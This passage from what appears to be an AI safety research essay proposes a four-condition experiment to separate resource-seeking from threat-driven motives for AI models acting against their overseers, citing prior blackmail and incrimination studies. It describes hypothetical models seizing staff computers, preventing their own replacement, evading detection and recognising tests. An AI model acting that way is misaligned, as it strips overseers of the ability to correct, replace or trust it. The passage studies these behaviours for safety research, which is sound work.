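Anthropic's blackmail study is less open to criticism than some others because it varied the two pressures separately. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against the suspicion that models do serious harm only when researchers script a threatening scenario for them. But it also supports the critics, because the agents acted for reasons that most of the fictional scenarios were not designed to reveal.

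Researchers have since developed ways to investigate such reasons. *Model Incrimination* argues that bad behaviour alone doesn't establish misalignment, because confusion can produce the same act, and proposes that investigators form several explanations and test each one. *Why did my model do that* reports that the most effective test is to change one feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, an apparent deception by DeepSeek R1 turned out to come from a tendency to stay consistent with its own past. However, a small edit to a prompt may change more than the investigators intended.

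The UK AI Security Institute has also begun to study which features of a model's environment make it act against its users. Its *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour* acknowledges that deliberate searches for bad behaviour cannot show how common it is in ordinary use. *Stated values, revealed habits* recommends reading test scores more modestly, as measures of a model's habits rather than its preferences or values.

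### An experiment that would separate the motives

The two tests that define the motives remove either the usefulness of what humans hold or humans' power over the AI. Researchers could do the same in a simulation. Suppose a language model runs a long calculation for a fictional institute, and more computing power would give a better result. The institute's staff have computers of their own, which they use for other work. The researchers would vary two facts independently:

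- The model's calculation either can or cannot run on the staff's computers. The staff find them equally useful in both cases.
- The staff either might replace the model with one that has a different goal, however well it behaves, or have no way to stop or change it.

This gives four conditions. The model also needs separate ways to act on each motive, since a single act could serve both. One option could let it take control of the staff's computers without becoming harder to replace, and another could let it prevent its replacement without gaining any computers. It should also have lawful options, such as asking for more computing time or objecting to its replacement. The researchers would separately record what the model took and which human decisions it tried to prevent.

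| Explanation | Only the computers are useful | Only replacement is possible | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource motive | Takes the computers and keeps them | Leaves the staff alone | Takes the computers and keeps them | Leaves the staff alone |
| Threat motive | Leaves the staff alone | Prevents its replacement | Prevents its replacement | Leaves the staff alone |
| Access for one task | Uses the computers and gives them back | Leaves the staff alone | Uses the computers and gives them back | Leaves the staff alone |

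To distinguish borrowing the computers from keeping them, each run would have to continue after the calculation was finished. The model should then have another project that could use the computers, because an AI with no work left would have no reason to keep them. In some runs, the staff should also be able to ask for their computers back halfway through. If the model had left the staff alone until then but tried to take away their authority after the request, its need for access would have given it a reason to disempower them.

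Staff who could not stop the model might also be unable to catch it stealing. Theft would then be safer in the conditions without a threat, making the resource motive look stronger there than it was. The researchers could avoid this by giving the computers an automatic lock with the same chance of detecting theft in every condition. If the lock detected a theft, it would delete the model's results without help from the staff. The experiment would then vary the shutdown risk *p* in the combined formula without changing the model's chance of success or its losses from failure.

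Testing all four conditions would also show whether the two motives reinforce each other. In a hypothetical result, the model might try to take decisions away from the staff in 2% of runs with neither motive, 6% when it could use their computers, 10% when they might replace it, and 30% with both motives. If the two effects only added up, the last figure would be 14%. The extra 16 percentage points would mean that many attempts depended on both motives, so removing either could prevent them.

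Detecting differences of this size requires many runs. Lynch and colleagues used 20 for each model, which was enough to show that a behaviour recurred. But if a model misbehaved in 2 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%. Reliably distinguishing a 6% rate from a 10% rate would take about 700 runs in each condition.

Criticisms of earlier studies suggest further precautions. Researchers should repeat the experiment with clear instructions that the staff's decisions take priority. If the behaviour then disappears, it may have come from confusion rather than a motive. They should write several versions of each condition, all in equally dull wording, so that the threatening ones do not read more like fiction. They should also include a harmless conflict with the same structure, such as two incompatible requests about the format of a report. *How to design environments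 for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directions and accidental nudges are easy to overlook and can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is unrelated to the model's motives.

After each run, the researchers could check that the model had understood the situation by asking it whether the computers would have been useful and whether the staff could have stopped it. People who don't know which condition a run was in should score it. They could adapt a rule from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) that scores a response by what the model tries to do about a shutdown, regardless of tone. A model that wrote sadly about its replacement but did nothing to prevent it would count as compliant.

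If a model took no action against the staff in any of the four conditions, it might have neither motive, or it might have recognised the test or expected to fail. Telling the model that it had a higher chance of success would help to separate these explanations. It should then begin to act on whichever motive it had if it had held back only because it expected to fail, but it might continue to behave well at any odds if it had recognised the test.
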